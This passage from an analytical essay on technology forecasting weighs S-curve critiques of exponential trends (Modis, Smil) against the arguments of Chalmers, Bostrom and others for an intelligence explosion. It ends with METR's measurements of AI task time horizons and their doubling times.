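Modis also needs a limit on how early the knee could come, since an early knee would leave much more growth ahead. He argues from biology that a seedling at less than a tenth of its final height may still be trampled by an animal, and claims that a process less than 10 percent complete "cannot possibly have a serious impact on society". In his example of American oil, cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport by the early 1930s, when cumulative oil production stood at about 7 percent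 of his fitted ceiling. That left room for a 14-fold increase. For Moore's law, he takes Gordon Moore's expectation of three more chip generations and concludes that transistor counts will rise by less than a factor of eight. In general, he thinks only about a factor of ten remains, too little to become alarming by the middle of the century.

Computing has already passed that limit on several measures. The table compares hardware from 2012 with later machines.

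| Measure | 2012 | Later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on one processor chip | 3.1 billion (Intel's Poulson) | 92 billion (Apple's M3 Max, 2023) | 30-fold |
| Calculations per second, fastest ranked supercomputer | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ (Titan) | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ (El Capitan, 2024) | about 100-fold |
| Calculations per second per $1,000, standard precision | 6 × 10¹² (Nvidia GTX 680) | 5 × 10¹³ (Nvidia RTX 4090, 2022) | 8-fold |
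| The same, using low precision on the newer card | 6 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁴ | about 65-fold |

Transistor count is the measure closest to Modis's own, and its increase is nearly four times his maximum. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer chip's advantage, because the M3 Max includes graphics hardware that Poulson lacked. El Capitan also cost roughly six times as much as Titan, so part of its speed comes from a bigger budget.

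Modis was right to expect a slowdown, however. Standard calculations per dollar doubled about every three and a half years over this period, far more slowly than on Kurzweil's curve. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil had insisted that calculations per second per constant dollar showed no slowing. His trend did slow over the following decade, but the remaining growth still exceeded Modis's limit of a factor of ten.

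Modis also underestimated internet use in the chapter. He put the ceiling at 72 percent of people in the United States, not much above 67 percent in the European Union and 33 percent elsewhere, and expected perhaps a decade of slow growth before another wave. More than 90 percent of Americans and Europeans now use the internet, as do around 70 percent of people in the rest of the world. Growth didn't slow as he expected either, and the number of users worldwide roughly doubled between 2005 and 2010.

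The premise about seedlings seems to be the main mistake. In 1985, when personal computers were already changing office work, Intel's 386 processor had 275,000 transistors. Multiplying that by 14, Modis's most generous factor, would have set a ceiling of under four million. Intel passed that number in 1995, and by 2012 its chips had 11,000 times as many transistors as the 386. A technology's effect on society depends on what people can already do with it, not on how much further it will eventually go.

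### Why the early curve hides its ceiling

A simple example shows why nobody could have read the right factor off the data. Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and at first double every year. One has no ceiling, one has a ceiling of a million, and one a ceiling of a thousand.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.999 | 31.04 |
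| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 999 |

At year 5, the quantity with the lower ceiling is 3 percent below the pure exponential, and the one with the higher ceiling is 0.003 percent below. Few historical records of technology are accurate enough to detect even the 3 percent gap. Yet the first quantity will grow another 32-fold and the second more than 31,000-fold. Knowing that growth follows an S-curve is therefore not enough to predict where it will stop.

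If the measurements can reveal a shortfall of 10 percent, an observer would notice the lower ceiling just before year 7 and the higher one just before year 17. In both cases, the quantity would by then be about a tenth of its ceiling. Modis's factor of ten is therefore roughly correct for a trend that has just begun to bend visibly, but a trend that still looks exponential could have a ceiling ten times its present level or a million times that level.

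Even if optimists are right that the ceiling is a thousand times higher, the slowdown in the same example comes only ten years later. A forecaster who badly underestimates a technology's potential may therefore still be nearly right about when it slows down.

S-curves can forecast well once the data include the bend. Modis fitted one to AIDS's share of American deaths, using figures up to 1988, and projected that the share would level off at 2.3 percent. Later data followed the curve closely until about 1995, when better drugs began to reduce deaths. But AIDS already caused close to 1 percent of American deaths in 1988, so his data covered much of the rise.

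An S-curve fitted to earlier data can give almost any ceiling. Modis found that world population since 1900 fits an S-curve that had clearly left its exponential phase by the 1980s. When he used data from the time of Christ onwards, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way. (He also says this curve is 23 percent complete, which would imply a ceiling of about 26 billion, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.) He says forecasts that far ahead are more suitable for fiction than for science.

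Modis reports that a logistic curve fits the history of US economic output about three times as well as an exponential, and he predicted that growth would gradually slow from 2013. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the logistic can never fit worse. The better fit shows that growth had slowed during the period he studied, but it is little guide to what would happen next. Since 2013, the US economy has grown by about 2.4 percent a year, compared with about 1.8 percent in the decade before.

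Smil agrees with much of this criticism. *Growth* discusses earlier writers, including Modis, who fitted an S-curve to Mozart's output and concluded that he had used up 91 percent of his creativity when he died at 35. The curve also implied that he had written 18 unknown works as an infant. According to Curtis, Smil produced four other curves that fit the record well, and they predict that Mozart would have written anywhere from fewer than 800 works to more than 1,300 had he lived to 50.

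American oil production is a more serious example. The geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that it would peak around 1970, but his bell-shaped curve also showed it falling back to its 1940 level by 2015. According to Resilience's *Growth by Vaclav Smil* (2019), Smil uses the case to warn against forecasting from a curve's fit to past data. Companies learned to extract oil from shale, and by 2024 the United States was producing more than twice as much crude as in 2010. That increase also undermines one of Modis's best examples, because an S-curve for cumulative oil production requires annual output to keep falling after the midpoint.

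Kurzweil and Modis drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Modis had gathered 302 major events in the history of the universe from various timelines, grouped them into 28 milestones, and found that the milestones came closer and closer together. Kurzweil used the data in a prominent chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis admits that some of his sources were poor, including his own guesses and a biology professor's class assignment.

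If the amount of change grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, the gaps between milestones keep shrinking by about half. The result is hyperbolic growth in calendar time, which Modis calculated would bring a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. This didn't happen. His own S-curve puts the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. But because the curve is symmetrical, he also infers that the universe will end in roughly 15 billion years, which is far more than 28 events can support. He acknowledges that the milestones may cluster near the present only because people remember recent events better.

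### When one S-curve follows another

Kurzweil answers Modis with a chain of S-curves, in which a new computing technology takes over when the old one levels off. Such a chain adds up to an exponential only if the new technologies arrive at regular intervals and each multiplies the previous ceiling by a similar factor. If one arrives every five years and the successive ceilings are 10, 100 and 1,000, performance rises ten-fold every five years and the overall trend is exponential. If the ceilings are 10, 20 and 30, the trend is linear. The New Atlantis gives farming as an example of linear growth, since one innovation after another raised its productivity over thousands of years.

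Modis replies that a sequence of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In his model, the individual steps take longest near the middle of the larger curve and get shorter towards the end, so their length can indicate how far the curve has gone. For example, a worker who notices that the product names on the boxes he loads change three times as often as they used to could deduce that the underlying technology is about 87 percent exhausted.

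Modis applied the rule to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone the longest before being replaced, and Vista and Windows 7 had each lasted little more than half as long. He therefore judged the technology 69 to 80 percent exhausted and expected it to reach its end in the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then lasted more than six years before Microsoft released Windows 11, longer than XP had, so the supposed final shortening was temporary. The larger S-curve may well exist, but its ceiling is as hard to find as those of the smaller curves.

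Better software can also get around a hardware limit. In his reply, Kurzweil cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel's calculation that a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Few problems have become this much faster to solve, but the example shows that the number of transistors on a chip can be a poor measure of what computers can do.

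### The record across many technologies

People debating trends often choose examples that suit their case. A LessWrong post, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, suggests that Kurzweil may have cherry-picked his, and Smil's list of slow improvements is open to the same criticism. A systematic sample is more useful than hand-picked examples.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested several proposed laws for forecasting technology costs. They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. They used each law to forecast costs from earlier dates, as if later data were unknown, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. A generalised version of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, did nearly as well as the best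 performer.

The winner was Wright's law, named after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, costs fall exponentially at rate wg, so the two laws give the same forecast. Nagy and colleagues found that production usually did grow roughly exponentially, which is why they could hardly tell the laws apart.

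When demand stops growing, costs keep falling over time under Moore's law, but they fall more slowly under Wright's law because producers gain experience more slowly. If Wright's law is closer to the truth, a technology's exponential progress depends on customers buying ever more of it.

This study weakens the idea that exponential improvement is peculiar to chips, but it is compatible with Smil's figures because the 62 technologies improved at very different rates. The sample is also biased toward successful technologies, since people tend to keep long records of those. The forecasts covered decades at most, and their errors grew as they reached further ahead, so good results over that range can't justify a forecast for the rest of the century.

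Even within computing, some exponential trends have ended. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, examined Kurzweil's statement that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially and found a mixed record:

- Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially.
- Processor clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004. Transistor counts kept rising because manufacturers put several processing cores on each chip.
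- DRAM, a computer's main working memory, had for twenty years quadrupled in capacity per chip every three years. From 1998 new chips only doubled in capacity every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 capacity doubled just once. Capacity per dollar slowed too.
- SRAM, a faster kind of memory, became cheaper much more slowly after 1990.
- The cost of hard-drive storage had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, and then stayed comparatively flat.

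Muehlhauser and Rieber accept that computations per dollar is a reasonable measure, because most users care about how much computing they can buy, not how the processor works. After clock speeds stalled, engineers kept that trend going by changing chip designs. But the freedom to switch measures makes Kurzweil's law harder to test, because if one measure stalls, a supporter can point to another that is still rising. A forecaster has to choose the measure in advance and explain why it matters for the prediction.

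### How much computing would be enough

The most useful reply to Modis came from Vernor Vinge, whose comment also appears with Modis's chapter. Vinge defines the singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, so for him the critical question is how much computation and software that requires, and whether progress will get that far. An S-curve rules out the singularity only if growth levels off before reaching that point.

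Kurzweil estimates from the physics of computation that price-performance could still improve by a factor of trillions. Modis thinks people will stop well short of the physical limits because they will no longer want more speed, just as they lost interest in thinner pocket calculators. He expects computing power to stay at least 25 orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's ultimate figure of 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. That would put it at 10²⁵ at most, which is about a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain.

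So far, demand for computing power has not fallen as Modis expected. AI developers now buy far more of it than anyone used in 2012. Vinge and Kurzweil both accept his strongest remaining point, that fast calculation alone may not produce intelligence.

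## The case for superintelligence without the trend, and why its authors avoid the word "singularity"

Modis's chapter appeared in a 2012 collection of essays on the singularity. In the same book, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that human-level AI would have a good chance of setting off an intelligence explosion, and they used none of the curves that Modis attacked. They began with a list of claims that many readers associate with the word "singularity" and that they had no intention of defending. Their argument does not assume that:

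- Moore's law will continue
- progress in hardware determines progress in software
- faster computers necessarily produce faster thought
- technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped
- progress in AI will speed up rather than slow down

They cite Kurzweil for exponential trends and Modis for S-curves, but take neither side. They also leave open whether an intelligent machine would be conscious, because the argument concerns only what such a machine could do.

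The last item on the list makes sense if it covers only the period before human-level AI, since an intelligence explosion is itself an acceleration. Progress could slow for decades and human-level AI could arrive late, but the explosion would still start when that AI took over the research.

In *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers to comment before publication. One of them, who had never read an article about AI, thought the list of disclaimers made the authors sound defensive, and didn't know what it meant to set Moore's law aside. The disclaimers respond to a dispute that such a reader hasn't heard of, and are more useful to someone who comes to the subject through Kurzweil.

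### Many routes to the same outcome

Muehlhauser and Salamon use the idea of a "convergent outcome", one that can come about in several ways, instead of a trend. Their examples are eyes and markets. Eyes evolved independently dozens of times because sight is useful and there are many ways to build a light sensor. A biologist could therefore expect eyes to appear without knowing which animals would develop them, or when. Similarly, developers might reach human-level AI by writing it directly, training it on data or copying the brain, and they have strong commercial and military reasons to keep trying.

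Muehlhauser and Salamon add that people tend to underestimate outcomes that can come about in several ways and to overestimate detailed stories. If a story needs five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If an outcome has five independent routes, each with only a 20 percent chance, the chance that they all fail is also 0.8⁵, so the outcome has about a 67 percent chance of happening.

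But the routes may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that one obstacle blocks all five, and that each route has a 40 percent chance of success if the obstacle is absent. Each route still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 46 percent.

The routes to human-level AI differ. Copying a brain requires better scanning, for example, while training a system requires data and computing power, so failure at one would be weak evidence about the other. It is less clear that there are independent routes from human level to superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon list several advantages machines would have over people, including more computing power, faster internal communication and the ability to copy and edit themselves. Any of these might take a machine past the human level. But on every route, further progress depends on researchers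 (human or machine) still being able to find improvements with reasonable effort. If improvements become too hard to find, progress will stall on all the routes.

One reader of the draft doubted that copying would help research as much as the authors hoped, because a billion copies of Einstein might all neglect quantum physics. Another, the newcomer, couldn't see how the survey of obstacles and accelerating factors supported the conclusion of a "significant probability" of AI this century. The complaint is fair, because a list of routes doesn't show how likely each one is.

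### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers made a similar case as a formal argument, so that a critic has to say which premise is false. He called his three premises equivalence (there will be AI as intelligent as people), extension (AI will lead to AI+) and amplification (AI+ will lead to AI++). The first should come true "before long", meaning within centuries, and each of the others "soon after", meaning within decades.

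All three premises hold only "absent defeaters". He uses "defeater" to mean something that stops people or machines from using an ability they have. He doesn't count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because that would reduce the argument to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. A lack of ability is not a defeater, so if machines lacked the ability to design better machines, his argument would be wrong.

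**Equivalence.** Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The physicist Roger Penrose disputes machine intelligence on the grounds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could use the same processes. The philosopher John Searle argues that a perfect emulation might still understand nothing. Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour for this argument, and a system that merely acted superintelligent would still transform the world. He allows a small chance that a non-physical mind affects the brain in ways no machine could copy, or that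 evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence.

Chalmers's two reasons don't rely on a growth curve, but they also don't indicate when human-level AI will arrive. In 2010, he put the probability of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

The second premise, extension, depends on how developers create the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He points out that human reproduction creates intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation has the same problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. To reject this premise, a critic would have to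 believe that intelligence, or our ability to create it, reaches its limit at almost exactly the human level, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

The **amplification** step goes from AI+ to AI++. If the first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, it should be able to design an AI₂ that exceeds AI₁ by at least the same proportion, and so on. After enough generations, the result is AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

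Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence on some suitable scale. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth passes that mark. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point. The thesis therefore has to hold for a while, but not forever, since a hundred generations of steady gains would be more than enough.

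Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design abilities was small on the scale of all possible minds, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person invented nothing important. This shows that a small difference in ability can matter a great deal, but it is only one example, and it doesn't show that whatever Turing designed would make the next invention equally easy. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the thesis largely because good ideas get harder to find.

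Any claim about a 10 percent gain in intelligence also depends on how we measure intelligence, and Chalmers acknowledges that the argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. In a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++.

The published paper does define them, and it also restates the argument without general intelligence. The restated argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps those who have it create systems with more of it. That ability would explode, and other abilities would increase too if they are closely enough connected to it. This answers much of Pigliucci's complaint, but it raises the possibility that programming ability could explode while, say, political judgement improves little.

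So far the argument would allow each generation to take a century. Chalmers gets from "eventually" to "soon after" by assuming that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the brain. This overlaps with the idea of a speed explosion, in which machines keep doubling the speed of their own processors, but it assumes considerably less. Electronic circuits already switch far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could think faster than people even if chips never improved again. Chalmers can also fall back on speed if gains in intelligence shrink, because a slightly superhuman mind running very fast would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

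He thinks a decision not to continue is the most likely thing to stop the process. When he asked cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point whether the government might try to prevent AI+, they generally thought it would not, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

### Bostrom's formula

Chalmers counted generations of machines. In a longer treatment of the same problem, Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked how quickly intelligence would rise:

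rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Intelligence rises quickly if a lot of skilled effort goes in, if improvement is easy, or both. The formula is only qualitative until somebody finds units for these quantities, but it separates how much skilled effort goes in from how hard improvement is, which are easy to confuse.

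At first, people do nearly all the work of improving the system. Bostrom defines the "crossover" as the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. After that point, a more intelligent system also contributes more design effort, which creates a feedback loop.

Whether the loop leads to an explosion depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence grows. Suppose the effort after the crossover is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, and growth is only linear. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, growth is hyperbolic.

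Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be low when machines reach the human level. He suggests, for instance, that developers might have everything ready except one last insight, and that finding it would take a system from well below the human level to well above it. He also borrows Yudkowsky's point that people think of a dim person and Einstein as far apart in intelligence, although they are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. Steady progress along that scale could look slow for years and then pass through the whole human range very quickly.

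*Superintelligence 6*, a summary written for an online reading group, gives two more of his reasons. A human-level system could quickly read everything on the internet, and its owners could make it more powerful by buying more computers. He concludes that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he can't exclude decades or centuries.

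A participant in the reading group asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on the way to that level. Events have supported this objection. Developers trained language models on much of the public web, using very large numbers of chips, while the models were still far below human level at most kinds of work. Developers have therefore already used up much of the advantage from reading and from hardware, so neither is likely to give a sudden boost late in development.

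The summary's author also doubted the argument as a whole, and listed assumptions that the chapter seems to need but doesn't state. One is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence, which plays the same role as Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Another is that a project reaches the crossover soon after the human level, or grows explosively before then.

An example from the summary shows why the crossover may be far away. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 percent of that time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The better search engine does help Google improve it further, but the effect is too small to notice. For strong feedback, Google would need a product that did most of its employees' work.

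The summary also tests whether more effort brings faster progress. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis and later fell back, yet several measures of technical progress continued in surprisingly straight lines. This was a quick look at a few graphs, and research can take many years to produce results. But if AI progress were equally insensitive to effort, a large increase in optimization power would achieve much less than the formula suggests.

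### Reasons for dropping the word

Bostrom opens his first chapter with the history of economic growth, including Hanson's account of jumps between growth modes, but tells readers not to put much weight on it. He writes that his is "not a book about 'technological acceleration' or 'exponential growth'", and that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises".

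In the same chapter he drops the word "singularity". He writes that people have used it in too many senses and that it has acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". ("Millenarian" describes the belief that a sudden, total transformation will bring in a perfect age.) Most of these senses and connotations have nothing to do with his argument, so he prefers "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence".

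His complaint about meanings is easy to confirm. Yudkowsky's three schools conflict in their strong forms, and a 2010 overview by the researcher Anders Sandberg lists nine meanings of the word. In one, progress becomes infinite, while in another the singularity is the inflection point of an S-curve, after which growth slows. So two people who expect "the singularity" could be predicting opposite things.

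The religious associations also bother people developing the technology. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, objects in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) to describing technological goals in terms of prophecy and salvation. He also thinks a "sci-fi" tone makes people take the claims less seriously. He uses "the Singularity" only as a name for the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, which he rejects because experiments and construction take time. Yet he expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Many people would call that a singularity, so he is rejecting the word and the most extreme timetable more than the general idea.

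Felten's mathematical objection to the term seems a weaker reason to avoid it. None of these authors expects anything to become infinite, but "explosion" doesn't precisely describe a growth curve either. An imprecise term does harm mainly when it leads critics to attack the wrong claim. For example, if Modis is right in his chapter that computing follows an S-curve, he has an objection to Kurzweil's dates, but Muehlhauser and Salamon had already allowed for S-curves in the same volume. A reader who saw only the shared word "singularity" could easily think Modis had refuted them too.

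The best-known case of dropping the word "singularity" was part of a business deal. Muehlhauser and Salamon belonged to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had helped to found. In December 2012 the institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, an educational company that Kurzweil had co-founded. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two brands, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2013). Researchers had also said in its market research that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan. The institute kept its mission and didn't abandon the idea of an intelligence explosion, but the new name separated it from a company linked to Kurzweil's very different claim.

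Replacing "singularity" with other terms hasn't ended the confusion. In 2026 two researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists, and chose not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people, including Elon Musk, apply it to any case in which AI helps to improve AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, or for a process that runs without people. Under the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement began when programmers first used AI tools to write AI software, but under the strictest it may never happen. The economists ask instead how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

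Even "intelligence explosion" has critics. One reader of Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft argued that the explosion has been under way for thousands of years, because people have long used their tools and culture to become better at inventing. On this view, dating it from the first human-level machine is like dating a nuclear explosion from the moment the bomb's casing breaks. The reader blamed the word "singularity" for the idea that everything changes at one future moment. Bostrom's crossover partly answers this objection, because it would be new for machines to do most of the work of improving themselves, though this could still happen gradually.

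### Those who keep it

Chalmers kept the word "singularity" as a name for Good's intelligence explosion. He thought it "not altogether inappropriate" for such a large and rapid rise in speed and intelligence, although he expected nothing to become infinite. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he still treated "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms. This does no harm in a paper that defines its terms, and it helped readers recognise a subject they knew from Vinge and Kurzweil.

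Other writers think the idea is important enough to keep using the word "singularity" despite the trouble it causes. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* acknowledges that the word's many definitions cause confusion, and defines it as an unprecedented break in human history, triggered by AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than people. This definition covers what happens to everyone else when such machines appear, whereas "superintelligence" only names a kind of machine. But it defines the change as abrupt, which is one of the main points in dispute.

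Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, uses the same word for something gradual. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he writes that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but he wants to reassure readers that people will adapt to each new ability and soon take it for granted. He describes technological progress as exponential, "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He also calls the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

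Altman thus combines all three of Yudkowsky's schools in a short essay. His milder claims are compatible, since AI could help with AI research while progress remained fairly smooth. But he also forecasts what AI and robots will be able to do in 2026 and 2027, which nobody could do from beyond an event horizon in Vinge's sense. His essay illustrates why Bostrom gave up the word "singularity". A critic of smooth exponential curves could reasonably criticize Altman, but the criticism would not affect Bostrom's argument.

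### Does the argument really do without trends?

A sceptic could say, with some justification, that the disclaimers are a way to escape failed predictions. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky relied on hardware trends in 1996 to predict a singularity by 2021, and later marked the article as obsolete. But the argument is older than Moore's law. Good had described an intelligence explosion by 1959, before Moore published his observation about chips in 1965. The writers who set Moore's law aside around 2010 were returning to something close to the original argument.

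The trend and the feedback loop are also logically independent. Good's explosion could happen on hardware of fixed speed. Moore's law could also hold for another century, and there might still be no explosion if each advance in AI took far more research than the last.

Each step of the argument needs a different kind of support, however, and trends matter more to some steps than to others.

| Claim | Main support | Does it need a historical trend? |
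|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is possible | The brain is a machine, and evolution built it | No |
| It will arrive this century | More hardware, data and investment | In practice, yes |
| AI will pass the human level | Engineers usually improve on a first version | Only a weak one |
| It will continue to superintelligence | Improvement does not become too hard too fast | No, but this premise needs evidence |
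| The last stage will be quick | Electronics is faster than neurons, and software is easy to copy | No |

The weak trend in the third row comes from Chalmers, who supports his extension premise by noting that new computing products soon make old ones obsolete. This is still a generalisation from the past, but unlike Moore's law, it doesn't require a particular rate of improvement.

These authors all need the premise in the fourth row. Chalmers calls it proportionality, Bostrom needs low recalcitrance, and Muehlhauser and Salamon need improvements that remain within reach. Bostrom notes that anyone who knew how much effort goes into improving a system, and how fast the system improves, could calculate its recalcitrance. Both numbers come from the historical record, so the authors can decline to extrapolate past growth but still have to consider how much effort it took.

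Smil's point that exponential phases end doesn't weaken this case for superintelligence, which doesn't assume they will continue. His evidence that engines, crops and batteries improve slowly despite decades of effort is more relevant, because it may show how quickly improvement becomes hard. But it doesn't settle the question for AI, because the physical limits on turbines may have no close equivalent in software.

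The authors rely on trends most obviously when they discuss dates. Muehlhauser and Salamon list the end of Moore's law among the things that could delay AI. They also cited Kryder's law, the rapid growth of disk storage, as a reason to expect larger datasets, and a reader of their draft asked whether bigger disks would produce useful data. That trend soon faltered, as Muehlhauser and Rieber later found, but developers still assembled enormous datasets, mostly from text that people had already put online. The forecast of more data was right even though the trend cited for it did not hold, as we would expect of a convergent outcome.

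Bostrom is more cautious about dates. He observes that the expected arrival of human-level AI has moved back by about a year every year since the 1940s. He consults surveys of experts instead of explicitly extrapolating a trend, though the experts presumably have recent progress in mind when they answer.

An argument that gives no date is hard to refute, but it is also hard to plan around. Chalmers's "within centuries" could be correct even if nothing happens in his readers' lifetimes. A government or company deciding what to do this decade needs an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive, which the feedback loop alone can't provide. The researchers at METR therefore start with the rapid growth in AI capabilities over the past five years, then ask whether feedback will make it accelerate.

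## Whether the measured progress of AI can be extrapolated

Smil and Modis aimed most of their criticism at curves of hardware and economic growth. People who forecast AI now rely more on curves that measure what AI systems can do, above all METR's chart of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR has found it doubling every few months, several times faster than transistor counts ever did, so if exponential phases always end, this one ought to end sooner. Another difficulty is that researchers have to construct a scale for ability, whereas they can simply count transistors, and their choice of scale helps determine the shape of the curve.

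### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps:

1. Researchers collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer program can mark as passed or failed. The version in use for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, the shortest taking a person about a second and the longest a little under 30 hours.
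2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
3. Each AI system attempts every task several times.
4. For each system, the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task.
5. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and plot it against the system's release date.

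The curve in step 4 has the formula

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the system has an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a four-hour one. Real curves tend to be flatter. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80 percent horizon was only a little over one hour.

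A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a human would need, though many readers take it to mean that the system works alone for 12 hours. AI systems usually finish much faster. The system's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not its chance on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always passed about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who already knows the code.

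Step 2 is weaker than it sounds. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that 29 percent of the tasks have no valid human timing, so their lengths are expert estimates.

### Three doubling times

In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It revised its tasks in January 2026, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these figures for some of the leading models. The last row is a later measurement.

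| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The doubling time now depended on the starting date. It was 196 days for the period since 2019 (METR rounds this to seven months), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The older set of tasks had given 109 days for the period since 2024. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4, which made the trend steeper without any change in the models.

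To see how much the choice matters, we can start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour and extend each trend to two later releases.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | Forecast for September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.4 hours | 7 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 6 hours | 19 hours |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 15 hours | 76 hours |
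| Measured | | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

The seven-month trend was METR's main forecast in early 2025, and within a year it was too low by a factor of three and a half. The 89-day trend came closest for Opus 4.6, but METR had fitted it with some benefit of hindsight, using models released as late as November 2025. It then overshot for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

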